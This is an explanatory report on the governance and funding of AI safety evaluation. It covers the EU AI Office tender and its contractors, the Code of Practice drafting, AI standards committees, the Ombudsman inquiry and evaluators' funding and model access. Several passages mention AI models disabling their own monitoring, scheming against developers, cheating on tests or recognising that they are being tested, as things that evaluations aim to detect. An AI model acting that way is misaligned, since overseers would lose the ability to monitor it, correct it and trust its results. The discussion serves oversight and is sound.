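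The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security. They have to cover subjects from nerve agents to manipulation, which may be why the Commission looked for help.

In 2025 it offered €9,080,000 in six lots, as reported in Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots each cover a kind of risk:

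- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber attacks
- loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, which come from the way AI and society affect each other

The sixth is for software and infrastructure to test AI agents. The Digital Europe Programme provided the money, and bids were due on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

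In the tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the Commission wanted contractors on the five risk lots to hold workshops with the AI Office and produce a model of each risk, with scenarios and thresholds. They would also build new evaluation tools, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure and a reporting template. On request, they would carry out red-teaming or uplift studies.

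The thresholds deserve the most attention. For loss of control, a threshold could be how often a model may try to switch off its monitoring before the AI Office opens an inquiry. Experiments alone can't determine that number, because it depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. The AI Office will take part in the workshops and can reject a proposal, but the contractors will help decide which options it sees.

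The consortium that won the weapons lot announced the award in February 2026. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads it, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Over three years they will give the AI Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models. They will therefore help to design the tests, propose the threshold for passing and assess some of the results. This is efficient, but a team that has spent a year on a benchmark isn't the best judge of whether it measures the right thing.

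The Irish Times (2026) found records of a contract for Epoch AI, which tried to replicate DeepMind's results, to support the Commission's work on loss of control. This is presumably the third lot. The newspaper also reported that the Commission had contracted METR and EquiStamp. The researchers won their contracts in late 2025, and their tools are meant to help officials judge how the risks from powerful models change.

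*Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a LessWrong post encouraging AI safety groups to seek such funding, says the lot closest to alignment evaluation covers systems that become too autonomous, deceptive, or hard to control or align with human values. The post gives the lot's budget as €1.8 million, the same as for weapons and slightly less than the €2 million for cyber attacks. If the work lasts three years, that is €600,000 a year for a subject on which researchers still disagree about what to measure. It would pay for a small team, but probably not for several independent teams to test each other's methods.

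The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the sociotechnical work with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Their project runs until the end of 2028 and includes a "technical compliance toolkit". FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it will do red-teaming.

The same few organisations appear repeatedly in this work. SaferAI reviewed UK AISI's methods before joining the EU consortium. SecureBio (2026) describes the EU work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI. Both the Network's guide and AI 800-1 cite METR's work. Few organisations can do this work, and governments that want good tests will naturally hire those that have done it before. But an assumption these organisations share could enter British, American and European tests without anyone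 comparing it with an alternative.

Outsiders may not be able to spot such an assumption, because the new tools will be private to the Commission. Keeping them private makes sense, since public questions could end up in a model's training data, and a high score would then show only that the model had seen the answers. But secrecy also keeps independent researchers from checking construct validity. The Commission could publish the reporting template and the general procedure without revealing any questions, and let a few outside reviewers read the rest in confidence. If it publishes nothing, some of the most consequential AI tests in Europe will never be cited.

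The European Commission is still working out what it wants from outsiders. Its AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and independent external evaluators should be, and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission calls its regulatory thinking on AI agents "only preliminary" and lists the tender among its preparations. FAR.AI, SecureBio, EquiStamp, METR and Epoch AI are all American. To "foster homegrown expertise", the Commission also plans a call for an EU evaluation capacity, which it expects to be running in 2027.

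### Independent chairs draft the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write it as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded Mila and chairs the International AI Safety Report. More than 1,000 participants gave their views, including developers, academics and civil society groups. The chairs produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text came out in July 2025.

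Technopolis Group helped the AI Office prepare the code before it won the sociotechnical contract. Its knowledge of the code will be useful in that work, since evaluators need to understand the rules they are testing against. But it has little reason to design an evaluation that exposes a weakness in a code it helped prepare. The AI Office could address this by asking someone else to review the toolkit.

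In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that studies lobbying, and its German counterpart LobbyControl complained that large AI companies had privileged access to the drafting. Model developers could attend special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings, where real discussion was much harder.

When it set up the process, the Commission had justified the workshops by saying that developers were the main addressees of the code and that all participants would receive minutes. The first reason has some merit, because only a developer can tell the chairs, for example, that a proposed test would take six weeks when the company usually has four between finishing a model and releasing it. But the developer also gains most if the chairs respond by dropping the test instead of asking for a later release.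 A biosecurity researcher in the same room might have suggested a shorter test that finds most of the same problems. A researcher who received only the minutes would learn of the exchange after it had taken place.

Access doesn't prove influence, since the chairs could listen to a company and still reject its advice. Outsiders can compare the published drafts to see where a requirement got weaker, then look for a company that asked for the change. They can't do this for the British guide, because DSIT released only the finished version. Even with the drafts, they can't tell whether the company persuaded the chairs or the chairs reached the same view on their own.

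Some researchers think the problem goes beyond one set of meetings. They argue that the EU's rules increasingly make large technology companies "co-stewards of regulation", according to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*. On this view, companies gain influence because the authorities rely on their infrastructure and expertise. The tender partly addresses this by paying for expertise from organisations that don't build leading models, but those contractors still need access to the companies' models to test them.

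Drafting in effect continued after July 2025, because somebody has to decide what the code's more general sentences require. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a long interpretation of a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing serious risks. It combines a legal analysis with lessons from other safety-critical industries and ends with practical recommendations, including a detailed checklist. It has a "research question", like an academic study, but the EU's catalogue lists only a Commission department as its author. An outside researcher may have written it, as Sotiropoulos did for DSIT, or officials may have written it themselves.

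A company that wants to satisfy the AI Office will probably pay closer attention to the checklist than to the sentence it interprets, which the chairs argued over in front of more than 1,000 participants. If the Commission publishes a similar checklist for the code's commitments on model evaluation, whoever writes it will have a large say in which tests count as good enough, possibly without anyone outside the Commission knowing who they are.

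## Who sits on the standards committees, and who pays for their work?

The two main committees for formal AI standards are SC 42 and JTC 21. SC 42 belongs to a joint committee of ISO and the IEC and writes international standards. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, set up JTC 21 in June 2021 to write European standards. Its main job is to produce the harmonised standards that the European Commission requested for the AI Act. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers.

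The request covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps employers choose staff. It doesn't cover general-purpose models, which the Code of Practice covers, so JTC 21 isn't writing tests of whether a chatbot deceives its users. But outsiders know more about who sits on JTC 21 than about who sits on SC 42, thanks to two investigations. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels lobbying watchdog, published *Bias baked in*, which includes a count of the members the group could find. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints against EU institutions, then examined how the Commission supervises the committee's work.

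### From proposal to publication

The members of both committees are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, and individual experts usually join through one of them. A standard takes shape in five steps:

1. Somebody proposes it. In SC 42 this is usually a national body. The proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least five must promise to supply experts. For the AI Act, the Commission made the request itself in 2023 and amended it in 2025.
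2. A working group writes a draft. A convenor runs the meetings and an editor keeps the text. National bodies nominate the experts, but in the room the experts speak for themselves and not for their countries.
3. National bodies comment. Each has a "mirror committee" at home, where companies, academics and others agree on a national position. The working group goes through the comments and accepts, rejects or rewords each one.
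4. National bodies vote. An SC 42 draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A JTC 21 draft goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body, and then a formal vote, in which large countries count for more.
5. The standards bodies publish the text. If it is a harmonised standard, the Commission checks it against the AI Act and the original request before citing it.

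CEN and CENELEC shortened their process for AI standards in October 2025 because the standards were late. They let JTC 21 publish a standard straight after a successful enquiry, without the formal vote, and handed the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts. By February 2026 the Commission had not yet cited any standards for the AI Act.

Experts have the best chance of changing the wording while the working group is drafting. National bodies vote on the whole document, so a country that dislikes one sentence must decide whether to reject all of it over that sentence. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work in practice, and that "maximum five" actually write the standards.

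According to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, the work often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. He says those who already have an internal policy can submit it and "set the frame". For example, a company that checks its hiring software for bias once a year might submit a paragraph requiring annual checks. An expert who wants a check after every update would then have to persuade the group to replace that text, while the company would only have to defend it.

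Some influence is less visible. One JTC 21 expert described abstaining in a way that "gets everyone else to object" and asking a clarifying question at the right moment. Convenors have more formal power, because they judge whether a group has reached consensus. When the study came out, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and the convenors of its working groups included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA. JTC 21's convenors are more mixed. According to the European Commission, Small Business Standards, an association representing small firms, convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

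The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows how much one definition can matter. This 2023 standard from SC 42 describes how an organisation should manage its work on AI. An expert active in both committees said that large American companies wanted JTC 21 to use it for the AI Act's rules on quality management. A Microsoft employee who had edited the standard in SC 42 was also JTC 21's editor for the subject.

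The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, partly because of how it defines risk. The AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers risks to the organisation. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a company could have weighed the harm a biased hiring tool does to applicants against the profit from selling it. JTC 21 agreed to review the standard line by line and keep what fitted. Corporate Europe Observatory estimates the delay at more than a year.

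The same expert said that nobody had challenged the definition in SC 42 until it came up in JTC 21. If this single anonymous account is right, the definition passed drafting, comments and national votes without an objection. It may have done little harm in SC 42, since a voluntary management standard can reasonably deal with an organisation's own risks. It became a problem when people wanted to reuse it for a law with a different purpose.

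That kind of reuse is common. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing were highly or very highly similar to ISO/IEC standards. Seven of those ISO/IEC standards had a named editor, and six of the editors represented companies. People who sit on both JTC 21 and its ISO/IEC counterpart, SC 42, told the researchers that JTC 21 is more diverse and that SC 42's participants are almost all from big technology companies. No recent official figures exist to test this. A 2004 study of ISO found that industry and consultants made up half the participants and non-governmental organisations 3 per cent.

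### Who pays for the experts

ISO, CEN and CENELEC don't pay the experts who write their standards. The experts, or more often their employers, pay for their time, travel and hotels. In November 2025, JTC 21 held a four-day plenary meeting in Copenhagen, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A large company can easily absorb the cost of sending someone to such a meeting, but a university lecturer has to find money for the fare and someone to teach that week's classes.

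National bodies also charge membership fees. A multinational with offices in several countries can pay several fees and join several delegations. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, recalled experts defending a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company. Another expert saw people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realised they had "the same line manager".

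Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suggested that large companies also pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where they have no office. This is hard to check because consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent.

Companies also sometimes pay for the meetings. JTC 21 held its February 2024 plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials point out that the national body hosting a meeting chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the plenary after Dublin. Free meeting space is unlikely to change anyone's vote. It probably matters more that Microsoft staff regularly head at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation has to present the position that the national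 committee agreed on.

Experts assign CEN and CENELEC the rights to exploit their contributions, for the benefit of the national bodies, which earn money by selling the finished standards. Employers therefore pay for most of the writing, and the national bodies collect the revenue. This gives the standards bodies a commercial reason to keep drafts private. The European Commission agrees, and argues that disclosing preparatory material would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

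Public money pays for some people to take part who would otherwise be absent. The EU funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests in European standardisation. The European Commission publishes their average yearly grants, and CEN lists how many of its boards, committees and working groups each organisation had access to in 2025. Dividing each grant by the number of groups gives a rough estimate of the funding per group.

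| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant per year | CEN groups in 2025 | Grant per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1,650,000 | 212 | about €7,800 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1,370,000 | 215 | about €6,400 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | 58 | about €6,300 |
| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 | 236 | about €3,500 |

Even these amounts are overestimates, because the grants also pay for policy work, publicity and standards outside CEN. The four organisations together receive about €4.2 million a year to cover all the subjects on which Europe writes standards, including cement and toys. A few thousand euros might pay for one person's travel to a working group, but not for the hours needed to read each draft and propose better wording.

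The Commission's evaluation found that EU funding mostly offsets these organisations' costs. Corporate Europe Observatory says the funding is often insufficient. Both can be right, since a grant can pay for the meetings an organisation attends but not be enough for it to attend most of them. Natalia Giorgi, who represents ETUC, said that collecting feedback while taking part in meetings is a full-time job. Experts can also apply for money from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme, and the Commission has given other grants to bring in people from universities, small firms and civil society.

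The four organisations can't vote on a standard, but they can comment on drafts, join working groups and submit a formal opinion when a draft goes to enquiry or a vote. CEN received 57 such opinions in 2025 across all subjects, 15 of them unfavourable. Its committees must consider each opinion and give feedback, but they don't have to follow it. The working groups settle most of the wording, so the lack of a vote probably limits the organisations less than the lack of time does. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. ECOS, which has the least money per group, seems to monitor the AI work without taking much part in the technical discussions, according to the Commission.

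Anyone can in principle join by registering with a national body, as the Commission told the campaigners. But one expert from a non-profit took nine months to get access to the documents.

### How many members come from industry?

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's participants, and the committee's secretariat didn't answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for one. Under the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct, participants must also not reveal who else was in a meeting. Many members mention the committee on LinkedIn, so Corporate Europe Observatory's researchers searched the site for variations of "JTC21". They added people whom other members described as taking part, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages.

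Of the 143 people identified, 54 worked for companies, 24 for consultancies, 23 for universities or think tanks, and 13 for civil society organisations. The other 29, a fifth of the total, presumably include civil servants and staff of the standards bodies. Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent of the total.

More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, most of which had a single representative, and nearly a quarter worked for American companies. The researchers found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, and two from Amazon.

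The researchers acknowledge that their count is incomplete. The Commission told them that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, so they missed at least 57. If the total was 200, the industry share would fall from 55 to 39 per cent if none of the missing experts worked in industry or consulting, and rise to 68 per cent if all of them did.

Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to assume that some kinds of member are more likely than others to list their committee membership online. I expect consultants are more likely to, because a seat helps them win clients, while a ministry official gains little from advertising one.

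Membership lists from national bodies provide a check that doesn't depend on LinkedIn. Kroet reports in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* that corporate interests made up 56 per cent of the French AI committee, 50 per cent of the British one and 58 per cent of the Dutch one. Civil society made up 4 per cent of the French committee and had two of the 89 members of the British one. These committees instruct the delegations that vote in JTC 21, so their lists make it more likely that the study's picture of JTC 21 is roughly right.

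In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and said that technical standards need industry's knowledge. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it said that a questionnaire launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" represent more than half of the experts.

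A change in membership between the two statements could explain the difference, but so could the way consultants were classified. In the campaigners' count, 65 of the 143 people worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. If seven of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, the non-industry group would have grown to 72, more than half. The Commission didn't define "independents" in its reply or say how many people answered. The full results are on CEN and CENELEC's online platform, which requires a login.

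CEN and CENELEC said in a statement attached to the Commission's reply that their efforts to inform the public about the AI standards went "beyond what was customary for other standards". They listed a website, a LinkedIn group and the ETUC newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. They also pointed to the public enquiry, which is a real safeguard because an outsider can object to a bad sentence without knowing who wrote it. But they gave no membership figures and didn't address the claim that industry dominates.

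A head count can't measure influence, because a few members who write every week have more of it than many who only read the minutes. The study's interviewees also said that the few civil society experts on JTC 21 are very active and have improved the protection of fundamental rights. A better measure would be how many changes each employer's staff proposed and how many of those the working groups accepted. CEN and CENELEC could calculate this from the comments on each draft, but outsiders can't, because working documents are confidential.

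### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for documents showing the experts' affiliations, and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. It complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July. In August DG CONNECT, the Commission department responsible for digital policy, replied that it neither held nor had access to any document showing who the experts worked for.

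Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. She put 13 questions to the Commission in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, and asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. She also found it difficult to reconcile the Commission's claim that it was not responsible for the process with recent EU court rulings on standards.

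DG CONNECT's answer looks odd because the Commission had said in January that it could see the list of all registered members. The Commission later explained that the list shows only which national body appointed each expert. An official can therefore see that someone represents Ireland, but to learn that the person works for Microsoft, the official would have to ask or search LinkedIn, as the campaigners did.

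The Commission said in January that JTC 21 uploads its minutes to the platform after each meeting. Five officials in the AI Office unit that follows the work have access to the committee's folders, so they could presumably read the minutes, though their department said it did not receive them directly. The difference between having access to the minutes and receiving them matters because the EU's rules on public access apply to documents that an institution holds.

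Seven European Commission officials are registered with JTC 21 as observers. They have no vote, and the Commission says that they "do not take part in the drafting". They attend working group meetings, explain the law and warn of problems that would stop the Commission from citing a standard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fit together. The Commission can still influence the wording, because an expert who hears from an official that a paragraph won't pass will probably rewrite it.

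The Commission plans to rely on its own staff for the final assessment. It used the consultancy Ernst & Young to assess earlier standards on other subjects, but the firm has several representatives on JTC 21 and works for companies in the industry.

The campaigners wanted standards bodies to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on new laws. The Commission objected that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that sells AI systems. This is a good argument against copying all the rules, since a committee without such companies would lack much of the knowledge it needs, but standards bodies could still publish who employs their experts without excluding anyone.

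On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess how it would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. It had earlier cited copyright and the protection of personal data. Copyright may be a reason to withhold drafts, but it is a poor reason to withhold a list of employers. As for personal data, the French and Dutch standards bodies are subject to the same EU privacy law and already publish who takes part in their national AI committees.

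The IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes standards, goes further and publishes the names and affiliations of the members of its AI standards committee. Its rules count anyone who pays for a person's participation as an affiliation, so a consultant attending for a client has to disclose both the client and the consultancy. With a similar rule, JTC 21 could show whom its consultants represent without releasing any drafts.

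The Commission's reply satisfied Anjinho on several points, including its monitoring of the committee. But in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she wrote that important issues remained and asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has the legal means to demand more transparency from standards bodies.

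The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and standards undergo a meaningful review before the Commission approves them. She also noted the Commission's work to involve civil society. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions.

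The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to act on them. Her finding covers the Commission but not CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations outside her remit, so it doesn't settle whether JTC 21 has a fair balance of members. The Commission had already proposed new rules in October 2026 to speed up standards work and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

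## Who funds the evaluators and industry groups whose work is cited?

Employers pay for most of the writing on standards committees. The evaluators and industry groups also cited in official guidance have a wider mix of funders, including donors, governments and the AI developers whose models they test.

| Organisation | What it is | Where its money comes from | How its work reaches evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
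| METR | US non-profit that tests AI agents | Donations, including some from UK AISI, and a small EU contract | The Network cites its agent protocol, and AI 800-1 cites its elicitation guidelines |
| RAND | US non-profit research institution | Government contracts and gifts | The Network cites its advice on uplift studies |
| Frontier Model Forum | US non-profit whose members are six AI developers | Members' fees | It publishes reports on testing and manages a fund that pays evaluators |
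| OWASP | Security community run by a US charity | Members, sponsors and events | The British guide cites its lists of attacks |
| MLCommons | Industry consortium that writes benchmarks | Members' fees | Moonshot has included one of its safety benchmarks |
| AI Verify Foundation | Non-profit owned by a Singaporean government agency | Singapore's government, with technology companies as members | The Network mentions Moonshot |

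Volunteers write most of OWASP's material, and its sponsors include security companies that sell protection against the attacks it lists. MLCommons' members include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and its benchmarks measure their products. The AI Verify Foundation belongs to the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which also wrote the *Starter Kit* that the Network recommends. The foundation's Moonshot is therefore nearly a government tool.

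### The companies' own group

The members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Our mission* says it is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. The Forum's *Membership* conditions require a company that wants to join to promise financial support for at least three years.

The Forum doesn't publish each company's fee, but its accounts suggest that it is $500,000. Its first tax return, available on Siviq, a site that reproduces the filings of American non-profits, lists $2 million in membership dues for the year to June 2024, when four company representatives sat on the board. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives revenue of $3 million for the following year and lists six company representatives. The tax return also records exactly $500,000 still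 owed to the Forum at the end of the year.

Each member company appoints one director. Four of the six directors in the annual report have job titles in policy or public affairs, such as Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The tax return lists four of the five voting board members as "independent", which on that form means roughly that the Forum doesn't employ them or do business with them. All four represented companies that fund the Forum. The Forum doesn't say whether the board approves each report before publication.

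In its first year the Frontier Model Forum spent about $1 million, including $202,278 on lawyers and $165,105 on advertising. Its accounts leave out much of what its member companies contribute, because their specialists supply much of the knowledge behind its reports. Few outsiders could have written the volume on third-party assessments in its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* series, for example, which describes how member companies use outside assessors to confirm their results, add an independent method or fill gaps in their expertise. But the report recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate", and in practice the company decides when that is. A government that cited it as general advice on outside testing would be adopting the view of the companies being tested.

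The Forum also publishes on thresholds, and in May 2025 it described an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The companies know a lot about what their models can do, but they also pay for the extra assessments and safeguards a low threshold would trigger.

None of the Forum's reports is in the Network's bibliography or the British guide's reference list. But some of the money the Forum manages has gone to organisations that now design tests for the EU.

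### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum's four founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists. The fund pays for research on severe risks and for independent testing. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists the other contributors as Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

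The Forum doesn't say how much each funder gave, so the companies' share is unclear. It also reports the total inconsistently, as "$10 million+" on its website and $12 million in its annual report. Some of the philanthropists have ties to the industry. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, took part in it.

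The Meridian Institute ran the AI Safety Fund at first, which kept the contributors at some distance from the grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes Meridian's grant-making arm as the "independent administrator". In the first round, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. That November the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, an average of about $470,000 each.

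The recipients were selected from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund requested these proposals in late 2024, when Meridian was still in charge, so Meridian may have done some of the selection. The Forum mentions a "rigorous review process" but doesn't name the reviewers or say whether the companies had a vote. This omission matters more than it would with an outside administrator, because the organisation that now awards the grants has a board of company representatives.

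Most of the grants are for work on biological risks, cyber security and AI agents. The grant closest to alignment evaluation went to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo is building monitors to catch "scheming", meaning that a model secretly pursues aims its developers or users don't share. FAR.AI received a grant to study how far attacks on language models outpace their defences, and SecureBio and Nemesys Insights received grants to test models for dangerous abilities.

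FAR.AI, SecureBio and Nemesys are also half of the team that won the EU contract for weapons tests, which will draw on "available evaluation work", according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The AI Safety Fund has paid for some of the work the tests could draw on. SecureBio used the fund's money to build the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about troubleshooting virus experiments, with photographs and microscope images. Nemesys used it to develop about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats.

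If the team adopts the virology test, the AI Office would judge models from OpenAI and Anthropic partly with questions that the two companies helped pay for. It might still be the best test available. A more practical worry is that the questions could reach the people who train the models, because SecureBio makes them available to safety teams as well as to regulators and academics. If a developer's safety team has the questions, the AI Office would want to know that this never happened.

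The overlap is unsurprising in such a small field. It is weak evidence that AI companies influenced the European tests, because the grants and the contract pay for different projects and nobody has shown that a company asked for anything in return. But an organisation that hopes for another grant has a reason to stay on good terms with the contributors, and SecureBio and Nemesys have each received money for more than one project.

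Outsiders would learn more from the grant agreements than from the list of names. For instance, a clause that let contributors read results before publication would be a reason to worry about the benchmarks. The Commission could also ask its contractors what they have received from AI developers in the past few years and publish the answers.

### Donors and government contracts

METR relies mainly on donations. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED, the organisation behind TED Talks. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Project Canary, which METR runs jointly with RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR, more than five times the Forum's revenue in 2025. METR planned to spend its share on testing how well models can act on their own, while RAND's part is mostly about misuse.

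METR's website also lists Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, people from the trading firm Jane Street and many others as donors, without giving amounts. Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, so evaluators that refuse company money share some donors with those that accept it.

METR also lists UK AISI as a donor. UK AISI works with METR and belongs to the Network, whose guide refers evaluators to METR's protocol. METR belongs to NIST's consortium and advises the EU AI Office on loss of control under a contract that provides a small part of its income. It has also contributed to two standards for evaluation methods, STREAM and AEF-1, according to its *Careers* page. Governments that cite METR are therefore often citing an organisation they pay or work with. Their familiarity with its methods is a reason to trust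 their judgement, but also a reason not to count their citations as independent confirmation.

RAND's funding statements vary in detail. In *A Response to NIST AI 800-1*, published in September 2024, RAND asks NIST for more specific advice on rewards for people who report flaws, the kinds of attacker a developer should prepare for, and risk thresholds. Readers can check whether NIST took RAND's advice by comparing NIST's two drafts. The funding for the paper came from "gifts from RAND supporters", whom RAND doesn't name.

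Other evaluators disclose more. Epoch AI's *Our funding* page lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its date and amount. The entries for Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, add up to at least $34.6 million since March 2025. Nearly two-thirds of this came in one grant in October 2026. Publishing these figures may make Epoch AI look more dependent on one donor than METR, which provides a long list of names without amounts. But METR could depend just as heavily on a single donor without its readers knowing.

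METR may have reasons for saying less about its funding, since donors sometimes ask for privacy. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's system for sorting sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation. The system covers funding and relationships with AI companies, among other subjects. METR could still say what share of its income comes from its largest donor without naming anyone.

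### Developers decide who can test

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies still needs access to their models. METR uses "significant free tokens" from developers, so it can run their models without paying for the text they process. METR doesn't state the tokens' value. If an evaluator gave a model 200 long tasks, ran each ten times and would normally pay $20 per run, free tokens would be worth $40,000 per round of tests. If the developer stopped providing them, the evaluator would have to pay for them or run each task fewer times, which would make the results less precise.

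In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, listed free access among METR's "conflicting incentives". Companies had provided it for particular evaluations, and several also gave METR continuing access for its other research. A company that cancels an evaluation may have to explain why, but it can let research access lapse without anyone outside noticing.

Donors can pay for evaluators' computing, as Coefficient Giving did in July 2026 when it gave Epoch AI $600,000. But donors can't buy access to an unreleased model, and evaluators most need access before release, while the developer can still fix the problems they find.

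Developers usually control the terms of an evaluation. As *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out, they either invite an evaluator in or commission and pay for the work. Payment can create a conflict of interest, and an unpaid evaluator may still face limits on what it can report. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research on developers' control over evaluation, including the risk that people who probe a model without permission will lose their access or face legal threats. It also cites work showing that many rigorous audits need more than "black-box" access, in which the evaluator can only send questions and read answers. Black-box access seriously limits alignment evaluations, because the evaluator can count how often a model cheats but will struggle to tell whether a well-behaved model had recognised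 the test.

Lowering safeguards is another example. A released model may refuse to answer questions about dangerous viruses, so an evaluator who wants to know what a determined attacker could learn from it needs a version that refuses less, which only the developer can provide. OpenAI has promised to review how it handles requests for such versions and for internet access, and how it agrees the scope of outside tests. It has good reasons to be careful, since a model with internet access and weak safeguards can do real damage during a test.

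OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside assessment as protection against "self-confirmation" and discusses the confidentiality and publication terms for its testers. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic went further, committing to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. The evaluators would see models before release and could presumably talk to the people who built them. But disputes over what evaluators may publish have already begun to threaten their independence, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. It is also unclear whether they will get enough time and information to do the work well.

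The contract can address some of these problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers and evaluators agree in advance on access, security, conflicts of interest and legal protection. Suppose an evaluator finds on the third day that a model has disabled its own monitoring, and asks for the previous month's logs. If the contract already covers logs, the developer can't refuse just because the request has become awkward. The paper also warns that too much developer control over the evaluator's notes or records could make the assessment less credible. It suggests that evaluators disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, as financial auditors must.

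### The evaluators' own rules

METR and Apollo Research have nearly opposite policies on payment. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies. According to its *Why donate?* page, it also refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. This is stricter than the rule Barnes described earlier, which allowed donations from individual employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the total stayed below half of METR's funding. The new rule probably costs METR a lot in donations, because people who work on advanced AI are among those most likely to have both the money and the interest to give.

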